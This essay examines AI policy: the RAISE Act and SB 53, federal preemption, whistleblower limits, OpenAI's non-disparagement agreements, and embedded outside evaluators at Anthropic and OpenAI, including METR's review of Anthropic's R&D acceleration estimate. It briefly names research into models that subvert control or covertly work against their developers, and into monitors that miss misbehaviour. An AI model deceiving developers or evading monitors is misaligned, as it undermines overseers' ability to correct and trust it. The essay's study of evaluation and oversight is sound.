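On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York finished amending the RAISE Act three months later. Congress could override state AI laws by passing its own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but pressure for a single national standard has continued.

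Companies have a reasonable case for a national standard, since they might otherwise have to follow dozens of slightly different laws. The amended RAISE Act weakens that case a little by showing that two large states can agree on most of their rules without Congress. A national law could also be stricter than either state's law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect contractors as well as employees. It would cover reports that a company had failed to respond properly to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. That might include a researcher's report that a model was too unreliable to choose targets, even if the contract was lawful. The bill will lapse if the current Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027.

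### Limits on speaking out

Classification is the strictest limit on what an engineer working on a Pentagon contract can report. SB 53 protects reports to the state's attorney general, but an engineer who included classified terms in one could face federal prosecution. SB 53 also protects reports to a "federal authority", and an official with the right clearance could receive the details. The Institute for Law & AI warns that this undefined phrase may not include members of Congress, the people most likely to take an interest in a lawful but troubling contract.

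Trade secret law restricts reporting less than engineers might expect. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of law. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, or disclosures by someone who only thinks that a legal contract is unwise.

Companies can also use contracts to limit what employees disclose. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Sam Altman apologised and said he had not known about the threat to the equity, though Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such terms. Within days of the public criticism, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned equity and released most former employees from the agreements.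 Two years later, it also corrected the terms of its Pentagon contract within days of public criticism.

SB 53 prohibits contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports, but it does not prohibit non-disparagement clauses in general. A company can still use one to keep a former engineer from criticising it in the press. Sofia Liguori published a lifelong non-disparagement clause from DeepMind's employment agreement.

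Outsiders can judge these limits only if companies publish their whistleblowing policies. In its summer 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full policy, and that it had done so only after the reports about non-disparagement. Other companies may have published theirs since. The finding suggests that bad publicity has been more effective than goodwill in getting companies to publish these policies.

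### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, leading developers promised to give outside evaluators much deeper access. SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but does not require them to let those third parties into their offices.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, the evaluation nonprofit. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors, but that evaluators could study that material and share their conclusions. METR has six people at Anthropic, with company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs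 indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

Altman made a similar pledge of employee-level access in September. In November, OpenAI announced agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* with METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates model behaviour; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models.

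| | Subject | Access | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up research | Employee-like | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can require some; METR can disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models subvert control | Six people for four months, with a limited scope | Two reports | OpenAI may request them, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
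| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Model versions and records from that run | Independent | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models and selected tests for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | OpenAI may request them; the board's safety committee gets the full report |
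| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's staff | OpenAI can redact confidential information |

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower than the pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's decision to invite them though no law required it, but thought the company seemed to be retreating from its commitment. He thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work.

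Starting with a pilot is sensible because OpenAI would be letting outsiders see some of its most valuable secrets. Transluce expects a broader assessment in early 2027, although the two sides have not settled the details. It is taking no payment and can appeal to the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee if the company restricts its work too much. It will also publish which access requests OpenAI refused, so readers will at least be able to tell what the evaluators did not see. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to explain its own limits publicly as essential to the agreement.

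The rule on conversations with employees is more worrying for anyone studying how OpenAI makes decisions. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings. But if a researcher told Apollo that executives had ignored a warning, and no document recorded it, OpenAI could keep the claim out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo could then disclose only that OpenAI had declined and how this limited Apollo's conclusions.

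### What METR found at Anthropic

METR has already shown what an outsider with good access can catch. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Its policy's threshold for self-reinforcing AI research includes a doubling in the pace of progress.

METR had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration in that version was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

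Anthropic's public wording was defensible because its best estimate was below two, but the wording was more confident than the company's private view and made the threshold seem further away. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. Anthropic's own staff could have noticed the difference between the two versions, and some may have, but METR was able to publish it.

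METR's broader assessment took more than eleven weeks, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration.

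The public cannot verify much of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss.

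An earlier METR review had more restrictive terms, which let Anthropic veto the whole publication, but Anthropic removed nothing (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers had worked only from the company's internal risk report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. Deeper access helps evaluators reach better-supported conclusions, but it also gives a company more reason to hide the supporting evidence.

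In late November, a British parliamentary committee asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December but acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asking to see the report in confidence by 11 December. Confidential access would address most of Anthropic's stated objection, that rivals might benefit from the information, although Anthropic may still doubt that the committee can keep it secret.

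### Whether any evaluator examines contracts

METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire study how models behave, how well companies test and monitor them, and how quickly AI research is accelerating. None of the subjects they have announced includes customer contracts. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concentrates on models that covertly work against their developers. This focus is reasonable for experts in machine learning, and these dangers may well be greater than those of any one Pentagon agreement.

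Some of the outside evaluators' work could still bear on a contract indirectly. If METR found that OpenAI's monitors often missed misbehaviour in its own systems, there would be reason to doubt how well similar monitors worked for the Pentagon. But the finding would not show whether those monitors ran on the classified network, whether OpenAI could read their results, or whether anyone had raised the problem before the company signed.

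The Institute for Law & AI notes that SB 53 does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation, so a company could end an evaluator's access for reporting a troubling contract. Transluce has a partial remedy, because it can take concerns straight to the Safety and Security Committee.

An outside evaluator could usefully check a contract without publishing it. An evaluator with the right security clearance could confirm whether a technically qualified employee had reviewed the terms before signature and whether the company had answered any objections in writing. If the company kept proper records, the evaluator could confirm both from documents, without relying on the company's account of what employees had said.
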